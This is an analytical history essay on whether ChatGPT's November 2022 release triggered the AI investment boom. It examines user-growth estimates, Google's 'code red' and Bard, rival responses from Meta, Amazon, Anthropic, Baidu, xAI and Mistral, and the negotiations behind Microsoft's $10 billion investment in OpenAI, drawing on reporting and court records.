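# ChatGPT's release as a trigger for the AI investment and compute boom

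## What was released in November 2022, and what would make it a trigger?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it on the web on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. Since then, the largest technology companies have raised their spending on data centres and AI chips to record levels, and popular histories usually trace the rise to ChatGPT's release. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, published for the third anniversary, says that ChatGPT "accidentally started an arms race" and forced Google to declare a "code red", and that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others.

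### A free interface to an existing model

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. For the launch version, OpenAI (2022) started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year, and tuned it for dialogue in two stages. First, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to produce text like theirs. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well. OpenAI had already used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions.

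Software developers could already pay for models much like ChatGPT. Two days before its release, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, which had gone through the same kind of training according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022). Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and into its Power Apps software, as Kahn reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled as host of the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that ChatGPT looked like "the same thing" on the company's capability tests. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) described ChatGPT as an overnight sensation built on decades of research.

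Any effect the release had came without a large advance in what the technology could do. AI researchers at Google or Microsoft presumably learned little about language models on 30 November, but over the following weeks they, their managers and investors learned how many people wanted to use one.

### How OpenAI came to release it

Kahn reports that OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022, at first to improve its models with the constant feedback people give in conversation. Early testers were lukewarm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they didn't know what to talk to it about. For a while the company tried to build specialist chatbots for different professions instead, but that effort also ran into trouble, partly because OpenAI lacked the right training data. Brockman described the decision to release the general chatbot to the public as almost a Hail Mary, a desperate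 long shot.

Doubts about the model lasted until the night before launch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer by 2025, said on the podcast that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's leading scientist, asked the model ten hard questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Until about a day before launch, OpenAI planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5".

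People at OpenAI have given several reasons for releasing ChatGPT, and for doing so in November. In the launch post, OpenAI called it a step in "iterative deployment", the company's policy of releasing successive models early so that it and society can learn from their use. OpenAI later argued that early progress also leaves less of a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that developers could quickly use for much larger models or many more running copies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the podcast that the team wanted feedback as quickly as possible and that the approaching holidays were a deadline. On BG2Pod, an investors' podcast, he said that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a free demo and planned to wind it down after a month.

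The programmer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, understood from a New York Times story of the same name that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly "to avoid being upstaged by other companies". Kahn raises the possibility that the timing suited OpenAI because it was raising money, but the company told him it was a coincidence.

The fear of being upstaged bears most directly on whether the release caused the boom. If OpenAI hurried because it expected a rival to release a similar product first, it is a fair guess that a rival would have done so had OpenAI waited. At least one rival, Anthropic, had a product and chose to delay its release, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Willison's sentence about this fear summarizes a newspaper's reporting, whereas Turley, Chen and Brockman spoke under their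 own names about feedback, deadlines and a stalled project. But a company has an obvious motive to prefer their account, and the two accounts are compatible, since a team can want both to get feedback and to be first.

Accounts agree that ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI. According to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) reproduced, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told an audience in January that he had expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". According to Mayne, Altman had told staff at the Christmas party that the excitement would die down.

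OpenAI was also short of equipment. Turley recalled that the company ran out of GPUs, the chips that run the model, and out of database connections, and that the site was down constantly. He also said on BG2Pod that OpenAI introduced paid subscriptions to shape demand, as a graceful way of turning some users away. OpenAI would have bought more chips if it had foreseen a boom. Its surprise helps establish cause, because if even its own staff did not expect the demand, competitors or shareholders are unlikely to have reacted to it before 30 November.

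### How many people used it

Brockman announced that ChatGPT had passed one million users within five days, a mark that Kahn says Facebook took ten months to reach. This is the smallest of the reported figures but the best supported, because it came from OpenAI, which had the sign-up records.

Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the famous estimate, made by analysts at the investment bank UBS on 1 February 2023, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January. This would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave the UBS figure for the end of December as 57 million. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half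 years.

UBS made its estimate without OpenAI's records. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, by the analytics firm Similarweb, says UBS relied "in part" on Similarweb's traffic estimates. Willison notes that Similarweb infers traffic from information that some browser extensions collect. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reported a UBS figure of 123 million, calling it monthly active users in one line and monthly unique visitors in another. These measures differ because a person who opens the site on a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors, and someone who leaves without typing anything because the servers are full may still count as one.

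The New York Times had a lower figure from two people with knowledge of the numbers: more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, two months after the launch. Willison thought this much more reliable. UBS cited about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, and since one visitor can make several visits, the difference in visits is even larger than those figures suggest. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* reports Similarweb's count of 667 million visits to OpenAI's website in January, or about 21 million a day. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Similarweb counted visits to the whole website and the Times may have meant only people who logged in, but it's hard to believe they explain all of it.

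None of this casts doubt on ChatGPT's rapid growth. In the same Similarweb series, OpenAI's site had 18 million visits in November and 304 million in December, and an estimate that is too high by a constant factor still gives the right growth rate. Even thirty million users in two months would probably put ChatGPT ahead of TikTok at the same age. But the 100 million figure is an estimate, and people often quote it as if it were a count.

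UBS's estimate of 100 million users also came too late to have prompted Google's reported code red or Microsoft's new investment. Kahn's article of 25 January already mentions both, and UBS published its estimate a week later.

### Compute, capex and the market of late 2022

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers often measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Most compute comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

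Developers use compute for training, the one-off computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model. The cost of inference rises with every question users ask. OpenAI projected spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022, against revenue of under $30 million, according to documents that Kahn saw. Altman put ChatGPT's computing cost at "single-digit cents" per interaction. As a rough illustration, if each of the 13 million daily visitors UBS reported had one exchange at two cents, the cost would be $260,000 a day, or about $8 million a month, compared with the average of about $35 million a month that OpenAI projected for computing and data in 2022.

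Sums of that size are tiny beside the budgets of the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres at the largest scale. These are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta, and some lists include Oracle. Each of the first four was already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The first few months of ChatGPT traffic therefore cannot have physically required a data-centre boom. If the release caused one, it did so by changing how much future demand executives expected, or what they feared a competitor would do.

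Capex also often lags the decision to spend by a year or more, because a company has to find land and power, put up a building and wait for chips. The published totals combine AI servers with all other capital spending, such as Amazon's warehouses.

ChatGPT was released in a bad year for technology companies. The US Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to almost 4 per cent by November. Higher rates lower the value of companies whose profits are expected far in the future, because a dollar due in ten years is worth about 90 cents today at 1 per cent interest and about 68 cents at 4 per cent. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy with technology companies, lost roughly a third of its value in 2022.

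Heavy spending on AI was already under way when ChatGPT was released. Microsoft had invested $3 billion in OpenAI and built AI supercomputing clusters that it believed were the most powerful in the world. Rumours about GPT-4, OpenAI's next and stronger model, circulated at a research conference the week ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI was testing the model by January.

### What would count as a trigger

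Four tests help decide whether the release triggered a given response, such as an investment, a rival product or a rise in capex.

The easiest test is whether the response came after 30 November 2022. It should use the date of the decision, which for a data centre or a large investment can be long before the announcement. An earlier decision date almost rules out ChatGPT's release as the trigger, but a later one proves little, since many things happened after November 2022.

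Another kind of evidence is testimony from the people who made the decision that ChatGPT was the reason. A private email from the time is stronger evidence than an interview three years later, because by then everyone knows what happened next. Executives also had reason in 2023 to tell shareholders about an AI strategy, and they have no incentive to admit that a smaller company caused a panic.

The relevant measure is how far spending rose above its earlier trend, because spending that was already growing by a fifth every year would have set records in 2023 even without ChatGPT. The 2022 slump complicates the comparison, since an ordinary recovery can look like a boom when measured from the bottom of a bad year.

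The last and hardest test is counterfactual. A response fails it if it would have happened anyway had OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later or never. An event with several sufficient causes is overdetermined, so removing one of them doesn't prevent it. A response can therefore pass the tests of timing, testimony and size but fail this one, if another company's chatbot would have produced the same reaction the following spring.

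"Trigger" can mean three things, depending on how AI spending would have grown without ChatGPT's release. If spending would have stayed on its old trend, the release started the boom. If spending would have followed the same path but later, the release brought the boom forward by the length of the delay. If spending would have turned upward at about the same time but stayed below its actual level, the release made the boom larger. The release could also have had more than one of these effects, and a mixture of the last two seems quite likely before looking at the evidence.

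In all three cases, actual spending in 2023 is higher than it would otherwise have been, so a jump in that year doesn't show which case is true. Later years don't separate a delayed boom from a smaller one while spending doubles every year, because spending that runs a year behind is also exactly half as high on any given date. The difference appears only when growth slows, since a delayed boom eventually reaches the same level as the actual one and a smaller boom never does.

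## How did Google and other rivals respond?

The best-known response to ChatGPT's release came from Google, whose management declared a "code red" over it, according to a December 2022 New York Times report by Grant and Metz. They compared the declaration to pulling the fire alarm. Their evidence, which included an internal memo and an audio recording, dates from the first weeks after the release.

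### Who declared the code red

Accounts differ on who declared the "code red". The San Juan Daily Star's republished version of the December report attributes it to "management". In January, *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) reported that Google's founders had become involved again. A passage from that article on the blog Ad-wise (2023) says that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared the code red himself.

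At the end of March, Pichai denied on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, that he had issued a code red. When Newton and Roose (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, asked him what a code red was, he laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red." He added that some people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and that he wasn't quibbling with that. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) accordingly attributed it to "someone in management". In April, Fortune (2023) noted that Pichai had disowned the phrase without denying that a code red happened. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported him as saying that no code red took place, which goes further than what he said in the transcript. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, still says that Pichai issued it.

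Pichai and the reporters mostly agree that Google's leadership changed the company's plans because of ChatGPT. Pichai told Newton and Roose that he was asking teams "to move with urgency". A year after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) described the order as an edict, which was rare at Google. In this account, Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, called in four employees on a Friday shortly before Christmas and told them to redo their slides for a product safety meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives. Pichai had decided to ready a set of AI products immediately, and Walker had to persuade the council to give up its usual caution.

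According to the same article, Google's whole agenda changed in nine days. If those nine days began with ChatGPT's release, they ended on 9 December, four days after it reached a million users.

Pichai said he was surprised by how much people liked ChatGPT. The quality of the work did not surprise him, because Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and some of OpenAI's staff had worked at Google. He suggested that Google had paid more attention to the ways such models go wrong, while users saw what they could do. By December 2022, he was rearranging the company in response to OpenAI. Roose reminded him that when an interviewer asked in September 2022 who Google's competitors were, he had listed Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok but not OpenAI.

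Pichai was speaking to shareholders and regulators as well as to two podcast hosts, so he had reasons to play down any panic. That makes his concessions more credible.

### What changed inside Google

According to Grant and Metz, Google reassigned teams in its research division, its Trust and Safety department and elsewhere to develop and release AI prototypes and products ahead of a May 2023 conference. Other employees were told to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E. Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned to work on competing AI products*, citing Grant and Metz's Times report, adds that Google might limit prototypes to 500,000 users and planned to offer its chat technology to other companies through its cloud business. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) adds that the prototypes might have lower trust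 and safety standards and carry a warning about false or offensive statements.

By January 2023, Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to a slide presentation and two unnamed people cited in a passage that Ad-wise reproduced. According to the same passage, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned at Pichai's invitation. Pichai told Hard Fork that he had called them and held a few meetings with them, and that Brin had been "hanging out with our engineers for a while now". He made their involvement sound less unusual, stressing that both men were already active board members.

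Google also set up a fast-track review, which Newton called a "green lane", to approve AI products sooner. Pichai defended it as a way to remove bottlenecks in a large company and said that Google's commitment to safety work was "unwavering". Newton also said he understood, without naming a source, that for many employees the code red meant that bonuses and promotions now depended on AI goals. If true, this would be a substantial change, because Google would probably keep shipping AI products after the code red ended if employees' pay depended on it.

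The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* summarizes a Bloomberg report with the broadest version of the order, which required all of Google's main services with more than a billion users to include generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) within months. Unnamed employees described dozens of initiatives, and one said, "We're throwing spaghetti at the wall." A Google spokesperson replied that the company had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products internally, and that most employees spent no extra time on AI. Both accounts could be right, since a few teams can add a feature to Gmail or YouTube without changing other employees' work, but the size of the response is hard to judge from outside the company.

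Google met its own deadline by presenting dozens of AI features at the May conference. In a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted in June, Jeremy Kahn found them impressive but "somewhat incremental". He wrote that many merely kept Google level with Microsoft and other competitors.

Google had held back partly because advertising in search results supplied most of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question in full leaves users little reason to click on an advertisement. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a search startup, told Grant and Metz that this gave Google "a business model issue". Chatbots also make things up, and a false answer would have damaged Google's reputation more than a small laboratory's. Google risked little by waiting as long as no competitor offered a chatbot. ChatGPT made waiting riskier, which explains Google's behaviour more simply than panic does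 and fits the same facts.

### Bard, Gemini and a slower change to search

On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Pichai announced a chatbot called Bard in a blog post. Fortune (2023) reported that it ran on LaMDA, Google's existing language model for dialogue. In a public demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken it. Google opened Bard to the public in March, to tepid reviews.

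Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had deliberately used a small version of LaMDA, and compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. He promised an upgrade to PaLM, a more capable model that Google had announced in April 2022. Both models behind early Bard therefore existed before ChatGPT, and only the decision to let the public use them was new.

Goldman quotes Pichai as saying in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said that when ChatGPT was released, the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by months, and Bard's early mistakes are what one would expect from a product launched before its makers thought it was ready. His account deserves some suspicion, since a chief executive whose company was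 beaten to market has good reason to say it was close behind. Google had also been showing LaMDA since 2021 without opening it fully to the public, which makes "a few months" sound optimistic.

In April 2023 Pichai next merged Google's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into a single unit called Google DeepMind, a change he discussed on Decoder's *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023). Google had kept the two separate since it bought DeepMind in 2014. When he announced the merger, Pichai wrote about pooling talent and computing resources to speed up progress. The timing suggests competitive pressure, though by April that pressure came from more than one product.

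The merged laboratory built Gemini, a family of models that Google released in December 2023. Gemini is more likely than Bard to be a project that Google started because of the competition, since it was a new model that took most of a year to build. Users mocked Gemini's historically inaccurate images, and Google admitted that it had "missed the mark". Gemini then improved enough to threaten OpenAI, and in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" there over Gemini 3.

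Google's search engine changed more slowly. In April 2023 Fortune described Project Magi, an effort to add AI features to search, as another sign of panic. Magi eventually became AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, which Google introduced in 2024. Google took about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release to announce a separate, experimental chatbot, and well over a year to put generated answers into its main product for the general public. That order makes sense for a company that makes its money from search advertisements, but it's hard to reconcile with accounts of Google devoting all its resources to the problem over Christmas.

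### Testimony in the search antitrust case

The United States sued Google in 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. The trial on whether it had broken the law took place in the autumn of 2023, while Google was still responding to ChatGPT. Witnesses in court can be penalized for exaggerating, unlike people who give interviews or leak information.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the later ruling on remedies, notes that no witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to general search engines. This is surprising because Google had a motive to play up the threat, which would have made it look less like a monopolist. The government's witnesses had the opposite motive, so their silence is less informative.

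The testimony undermines only the most dramatic version of the code red story. A manager can order an all-out effort against a danger that is several years off, particularly if catching up takes several years. By late 2023 Google had also had ten months to watch people use chatbots and search engines side by side, so it knew more than Pichai could have known nine days after the release. But the testimony is evidence against any claim that ChatGPT was taking a large part of Google's search business in 2023.

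By the 2025 hearing on remedies, generative AI had become central to the case, beginning with the first witness's testimony. Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Yet Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent since it introduced AI Overviews, and a Google witness said that its Gemini app was not taking significant numbers of queries from search. The court concluded that chatbots might be having some effect but had not replaced search engines.

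The same opinion cites estimates from OpenAI and Google of how the competitors had fared. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85 per cent of the American market in December 2024, with Gemini at 7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude at 3. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with roughly 200 million for Meta AI, 140 million for Gemini, 75 million for xAI's Grok, 50 million for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and 30 million for Perplexity, an AI search service. That gives ChatGPT about 71 per cent of the queries to those six services. This share is lower than OpenAI's figure at least partly because OpenAI's breakdown doesn't list Meta AI. By either estimate, ChatGPT still had most of the market, though many rivals had appeared within two and a half years of its release.

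### Meta, Amazon and Anthropic

The Times reported in December 2023 that what happened at Google also happened at other large technology companies. They all had similar technology in development, according to a passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2023), but fear of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed them down. After ChatGPT, those fears mattered less. The investigation drew on corporate documents and interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, so it is strong evidence that companies generally became less cautious, though the account fits some companies better than others.

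Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers on 24 February 2023, but it probably began the project before ChatGPT's release rather than in response to it. Meta estimated in its paper that developing the models occupied 2,048 Nvidia GPUs for about five months. Counting back from the release puts the start in late September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. The accompanying documentation dates the models' training to between December and February, so Meta was probably running experiments on the same chips before then. Meta could still have changed its plans during development.

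Three days after that release, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI that pulled together teams from across the company. Fortune (2024) describes LLaMA's successors as the core of "a complete strategic pivot" to generative AI, two years after people had mocked Zuckerberg for going all in on the metaverse, his plan for shared virtual worlds. According to the article, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had built Meta's research around open-source work long before. Meta already had the research and the habit of sharing it, but the company committed more to them after November 2022.

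On 13 April 2023, Amazon announced Bedrock, a cloud service that lets businesses use language models from several developers, including Amazon's own Titan models. In a letter to shareholders published the same day, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Amazon had been working on large language models for "a while". His statement is weak evidence, because the phrase is vague and an executive whose company looked late would say this whether or not it was true. But Amazon could hardly have trained its own models and signed up several outside suppliers in a few weeks, so at least some of the work must have begun well before the announcement.

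Anthropic opened Claude, the chatbot it had held back, to customers on 14 March 2023. This is the clearest case of a company releasing an existing product after a competitor had launched first.

### The Chinese companies

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, had been developing language models under the name Ernie since 2019. Quartz says that China's technology giants "rushed to build their own chatbots", but it is more accurate to say that Baidu rushed to release one. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Baidu confirmed that it would launch a chatbot called Ernie Bot. Robin Li, its chief executive, showed the product on 16 March with recorded demonstrations. He admitted that it was imperfect and said Baidu was presenting it because the market demanded it. The general public got access at the end of August, when the Chinese authorities cleared the first such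 services.

Alibaba followed with its own model, Tongyi Qianwen, on 11 April. In February, Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, had already announced that he would put $50 million of his own money into building a Chinese OpenAI. Over the following months, other entrepreneurs founded Moonshot AI and Baichuan with similar aims.

Google could worry about losing searches to ChatGPT, but Baidu had no immediate prospect of losing Chinese users to it because OpenAI did not offer it in China. Chinese companies were mainly responding to proof that people wanted such a product, and perhaps to the fear that a domestic competitor would supply it first.

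### New companies: xAI and Mistral

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, announced it in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. He publicly tied the project to ChatGPT in April, when he told Fox News that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct and that he would create an alternative, which he then called TruthGPT. But he might have started a rival laboratory even without ChatGPT. He had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and Pichai recalled on Hard Fork that Musk was already deeply concerned about AI safety eight years before the interview. The month he incorporated xAI, Musk also signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI models.

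Mistral, in Paris, is a clearer example of a startup from the boom. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to found it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on LLaMA at Meta. It released its first model that September. The founders had the skills to build such a model before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's release probably made it much easier for them to find investors, although that is an inference from the timing.

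The table lists the main responses. "Inferred" means that the evidence for a link to ChatGPT's release is timing or general reports about the industry.

| Response | When work began | Launch | Stated link to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Bard | LaMDA existed by 2021; order to ready products, December 2022 | Announced 6 February 2023, opened in March | Yes: internal memo in Grant and Metz; Pichai's call for urgency |
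| Google: AI Overviews | Under way as Project Magi by April 2023 | 2024 | Fortune links Magi to alarm over AI rivals |
| Google: DeepMind merger and Gemini | 2023 | Merger April 2023, Gemini December 2023 | Inferred |
| Meta: LLaMA | About September 2022 | 24 February 2023 | Doubtful, because work began earlier |
| Meta: generative AI product group | Not known | 27 February 2023 | Inferred |
| Anthropic: Claude | Before ChatGPT | 14 March 2023 | Inferred |
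| Baidu: Ernie Bot | Ernie models from 2019 | Shown 16 March 2023, public in August | Li cited market demand |
| Alibaba: Tongyi Qianwen | Not known | 11 April 2023 | Inferred |
| Amazon: Bedrock | "A while" before April 2023, according to Jassy | Announced 13 April 2023 | Inferred |
| xAI: Grok | Company incorporated March 2023 | November 2023 | Yes: Musk wanted an alternative |
| Mistral: first model | Company founded April 2023 | September 2023 | Inferred |

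The earliest products, from Google, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu, all drew on work from before ChatGPT's release. Nobody can build a competitive language model from nothing in ten weeks, so an early launch suggests that the project was already under way. The release mostly changed when these companies gave the public access, and may not have changed even that for Meta. Gemini, Meta's product group and the new laboratories in Paris, California and Beijing all started after November 2022 and took longer to appear. They probably matter more for chip demand. Opening an existing model to the public adds running costs, but each new laboratory wants to train its own models, and then larger ones.

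### Were GPT-4 and LLaMA the real causes?

OpenAI also released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. A sceptic could argue that rivals were responding to GPT-4, and that ChatGPT gets the credit only because it was famous.

GPT-4's release on 14 March came too late to have caused the first wave of responses. By then Google had reassigned its teams and announced Bard, Baidu had promised Ernie Bot, Zuckerberg had created his product group and Musk had incorporated xAI. Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4 and must have prepared it earlier. Executives may have acted on earlier rumours of GPT-4, and Microsoft had put the model into Bing in February. But the memo that Grant and Metz obtained concerned the threat from ChatGPT, and Pichai spoke about how users had received ChatGPT.

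From the middle of March, the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are much harder to separate. In the following weeks, Google merged its laboratories, Mistral was founded and Amazon announced Bedrock. Even critics were using GPT-4 as a benchmark, since the open letter that Musk signed asked laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful. GPT-4 also reached most of its first users through ChatGPT's paid version and gave people a reason to keep paying for it, so it is odd to treat the two as competing explanations. My best guess is that GPT-4 made the second wave of responses larger and more urgent than ChatGPT alone would have.

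Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models (the numbers a model learns in training) only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week someone had posted them online. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run and modify the models. In mid-March, researchers at Stanford turned the smallest version into a passable imitation of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $600 by training it further on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's model. In a document that leaked in May, a Google researcher argued that open-source developers would overtake both Google and OpenAI. "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI," he wrote, according to Quartz.

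LLaMA's weights became available too late to explain the code red, Bard or Baidu's announcement, and Quartz says that Google ignored the memo. Their availability much better explains why many small companies and research groups entered the field from the spring of 2023, since it spared them the cost of training a model from scratch. Meta seems to have begun LLaMA before ChatGPT came out, so some of that growth might have happened without ChatGPT's release. But most of the people who downloaded the weights in March had been using ChatGPT over the winter, and many of them wanted a similar model of their own.

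## Did ChatGPT cause Microsoft's ten-billion-dollar investment?

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, 54 days after ChatGPT's release. The two companies had been negotiating since the summer of 2022, and OpenAI's staff had heard that year that Microsoft might invest as much as $10 billion. ChatGPT therefore can't have started those talks, though it may have affected whether Microsoft signed, what it paid and how it used OpenAI's models afterwards.

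Most of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business and Microsoft of helping them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the largely undisputed facts in a January 2026 order, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents and warned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft was after profit, and Microsoft wanted to show that it had taken a risk, but neither side had an obvious reason to misdate the negotiations. In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict does not settle what Microsoft's motives were.

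| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion and build OpenAI a supercomputer | Contracts cited in the court order |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest $2 billion more and add supercomputing capacity | Contracts cited in the court order |
| April 2022 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warns colleagues about becoming IBM | Email shown at the trial |
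| During 2022 | Altman tells staff what would justify a further investment of up to $10 billion | Notes and sworn testimony of an OpenAI executive |
| Summer 2022 | Negotiations begin | GeekWire's account, based on court documents |
| 20 October 2022 | "Advanced talks" become public | Press reports |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public record |
| End of 2022 | Target date for closing the deal | Investor documents described by unnamed sources |
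| January 2023 | Microsoft's board receives a memo with a figure of $92 billion for the return | Memo shown at the trial |
| 23 January 2023 | The companies announce the investment | Public announcement, with the sum confirmed later |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing | Public record |

### The two earlier investments

In 2017, OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella that he wouldn't "take a complete bath" to win the business, and OpenAI went to Google instead. Two years later, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, examined how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and became "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded Scott's email about this to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest.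 Microsoft was therefore funding OpenAI partly out of fear of Google three years before ChatGPT's release.

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, in return for up to $20 billion of its future profits, and to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) describes a machine with 10,000 graphics cards. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest another $2 billion, in return for up to $12 billion of future profits, and promised more supercomputing capacity.

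The companies didn't disclose the 2021 investment until January 2023. Reporters who covered the coming deal that month therefore compared $10 billion with a single earlier investment of about $1 billion (for example, Bass, 2023, *Microsoft escalates talks with the chatbot threatening Google’s dominance*). The comparison made Microsoft's interest look more sudden than it was. The three agreements came 20 and 22 months apart, so the date of the last one needs no special explanation, but its size does, because it was five times as large as the one before.

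### What the companies had settled before ChatGPT

The earliest evidence for the $10 billion figure comes from Mira Murati, who ran applied AI and partnerships at OpenAI in 2022. In sworn testimony before the trial, she discussed notes she had written at the time. The goal people at OpenAI cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told them that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion.

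The notes are Murati's record of Altman's account of what Microsoft had said, so they don't prove that Microsoft had offered the money. But she wrote them before anyone had sued over the deal. A revenue target for 2022 also makes little sense as a condition unless OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed it well before December.

On 20 October 2022, almost six weeks before ChatGPT's release, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was in "advanced talks" with Microsoft. SiliconANGLE, summarizing the reports the next day, said that the sum and the valuation were unclear.

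Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) made the $10 billion figure public on 9 January 2023. According to its unnamed sources, Microsoft would take 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its money. It would then hold 49 per cent of the company, other investors another 49 per cent and OpenAI's nonprofit parent 2 per cent. Prospective investors had received documents with these terms "in recent weeks", which could have been before or after ChatGPT's release on 30 November. The documents gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing. A deal this complicated would be hard to draft and close within a month, so the main terms probably existed in some form before ChatGPT became popular. Bass, also relying on unnamed sources, wrote that the companies had been discussing the deal for months and that Microsoft would pay over several years.

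The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* suggests that Musk knew of the $10 billion in late 2022, when he texted Altman to complain of a "bait and switch". But the article is unreliable on dates. It also says that Microsoft's directors received the January 2023 memo a month before the announcement, which is impossible because the announcement came on 23 January.

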